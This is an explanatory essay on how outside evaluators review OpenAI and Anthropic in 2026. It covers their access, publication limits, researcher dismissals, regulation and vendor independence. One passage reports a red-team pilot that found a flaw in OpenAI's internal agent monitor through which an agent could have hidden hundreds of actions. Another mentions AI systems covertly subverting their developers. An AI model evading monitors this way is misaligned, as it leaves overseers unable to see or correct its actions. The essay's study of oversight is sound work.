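On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the November programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

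OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Von Arx has the stronger argument about what Altman promised, since an employee can talk to most colleagues without permission. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under a White House accord, which requires less than Altman pledged, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge. He still welcomed the programme because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and chose credible partners.

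OpenAI has a good reason to start with named claims. Six people can't examine a whole company in four months, but an evaluator with a defined claim can say clearly whether the evidence supported it. The weakness is that whoever chooses the claims can miss a risk. The July breach came through a software service that few people would have thought to include in June.

### What they may publish

In November 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let the company review and approve anything its assessors published, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Sample contract clauses that OpenAI also released treat as confidential the contract's terms and anything an evaluator learns from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator had found something alarming in the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it would have needed written permission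 to mention it. One clause lifts confidentiality for anything that isn't a trade secret, but only after two years, when such a warning would be mostly out of date.

A 2026 pilot gave evaluators better access but weaker rights to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, although OpenAI had them accompanied on site. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they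 could in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

By then, both developers had promised evaluators more freedom. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic seems to have softened its position by 8 October, a week before it announced the METR agreement.

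Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said it let familiar evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, and kept the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with the leaks, because a company can ask for strict terms and settle for looser ones.

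The companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a ban on working at two companies at once would restrict a very small pool of qualified people and make it harder to notice that two developers share a problem.

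METR published its preferred terms on 14 October, the day before the Anthropic announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its agreement with Anthropic provides for openness about redactions, and METR has promised to describe its scope and limitations in its report.

Under an unusual rule in its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs were missing, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

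The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from mistaken claims by employees. It also gives the company the most control over facts that only its staff know. The number of confirmations OpenAI declined therefore matters when reading the final report, because a dozen refusals would be meaningful even if one might not be.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which raised the question of whether employees will talk to evaluators at all. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach.

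OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their chats with the researcher to disappear.

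The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. According to the letter the three published, he had removed sensitive details from his material before passing it on. The three researchers had also been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to monitor.

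Outsiders can't settle this. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution among people who discuss sensitive work. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence, but without it outsiders have only the company's word. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputed departures from the company.

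Whoever is right, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outsiders will be careful about what she tells Apollo. The three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

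### The arrangements side by side

The last row is the vendor of the bank's guardrail, for comparison.

| Checker | Chosen by | Paid by | May see | May publish | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless they decline | Mostly models intended for release, and more where a test needs it | What OpenAI approves | No |
| METR and Redwood, summer pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; Redwood unclear | Internal code, documents and some staff | A summary, with redactions they couldn't disclose themselves | No |
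| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a Risk Report | What Anthropic approves | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute | No |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less freely than METR | No |
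| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Evidence on four agreed claims, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain | No |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | One large training run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | No |
| Guardrail vendor at the bank | Bank | Bank | The bank's traffic | Depends on the contract | Yes, one action at a time |

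### What a finding can change

Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision fails on enforcement. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can report that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on the report.

A finding can still influence what a company does. OpenAI says it repaired its monitoring after the summer pilot, and five days after METR published its November assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. But each company chose how to respond, and one under more commercial pressure might have chosen differently.

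Before Apollo Research signed with OpenAI, it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026), which warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. The paper focuses on the risk that AI systems covertly subvert their developers, borrows from auditing in other dangerous industries, and describes its principles as a minimal starting point. It proposes that a developer state its safety claims, that evaluators try to verify or refute them, and that the public see the result. The four claims in Apollo's OpenAI pilot follow this design. The pilot does less to ensure that findings carry weight, because no published term obliges OpenAI to do anything if a claim turns out to be false.

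Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors suggest grading audits by how much confidence they support. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers compare METR's work at Anthropic with Goodfire's at OpenAI, both of which are called "embedded".

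An evaluator with every freedom in the table could still reach the wrong answer if its methods are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. METR wrote in an early statement that people should not regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those projects were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements and didn't amount to meaningful oversight.

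### What law and agreements require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed in September 2026, commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices. The commitment is voluntary. A company picks its own auditor and faces no legal penalty under the Accord if the report is bad.

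The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developers' own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators. It may skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A developer must take a bad result into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the European Commission can demand changes or impose fines under the AI Act.

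From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the developers its law covers. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as whether a company has a working risk committee. It is a poor way to catch an event like the Hugging Face breach, which was over within days, unless the auditor also checks how staff handled the alerts that came before it.

Two Californian bills tried to address how AI developers choose their auditors. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Under either bill, a company could still have chosen from a list that it hadn't drawn up itself.

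For now, the strongest consequences come from the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A state that sues can demand documents a company would have redacted from an evaluator's report. But it usually gets them long after the event, while an embedded evaluator might have seen them when staff could still act on them.

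### When a tool vendor changes hands

The bank chooses and pays for its guardrail, so the vendor is more directly accountable to the bank than any evaluator is to the public, though that can change when someone buys the vendor.

Security companies have bought many of the specialists. Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, which makes LLM Guard. In September 2025, Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, and F5 announced one to buy CalypsoAI. None of these buyers trains frontier models, so the products remain third-party tools. The bank's concern is that a guardrail may get less attention once it becomes one feature in a large security package, and that the new owner may tune it to work best with its other products.

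A vendor can also lose its independence when a developer buys it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes an automated testing tool. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, the tool is no longer third-party for agents built on OpenAI's models, because the same company makes the model and the test. It would still be third-party for agents built on Google's models, but its owner would be a competitor with an interest in finding Google's faults.

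The software might not get worse, and a developer could even improve it using information about its own models that no independent vendor has. But the bank loses a reason to believe a clean test result. If the tool missed a weakness in an OpenAI model, the bank couldn't tell whether the cause was an honest mistake or a decision about which tests to fund.

Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence that its founders want to stay independent. But an assessor that knows its client might buy it has an incentive to please that client, and a contract on fees and redactions doesn't remove it.

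Apollo has a different conflict of interest, because it sells its monitoring product, Watcher, while assessing whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour in its own models. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is poor would help Apollo sell monitoring, but Apollo also hopes for further access, which gives it a reason to write a gentler report. Readers can't assume that these two pressures cancel out, so Apollo's methods and evidence matter more than its motives. However, OpenAI controls how much of that evidence readers see.

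The bank's position is easier because it can test whether its guardrail still works without judging anyone's motives. If it keeps the attacks and ordinary messages from its original trial, it can rerun them whenever the vendor changes owner and compare the results.
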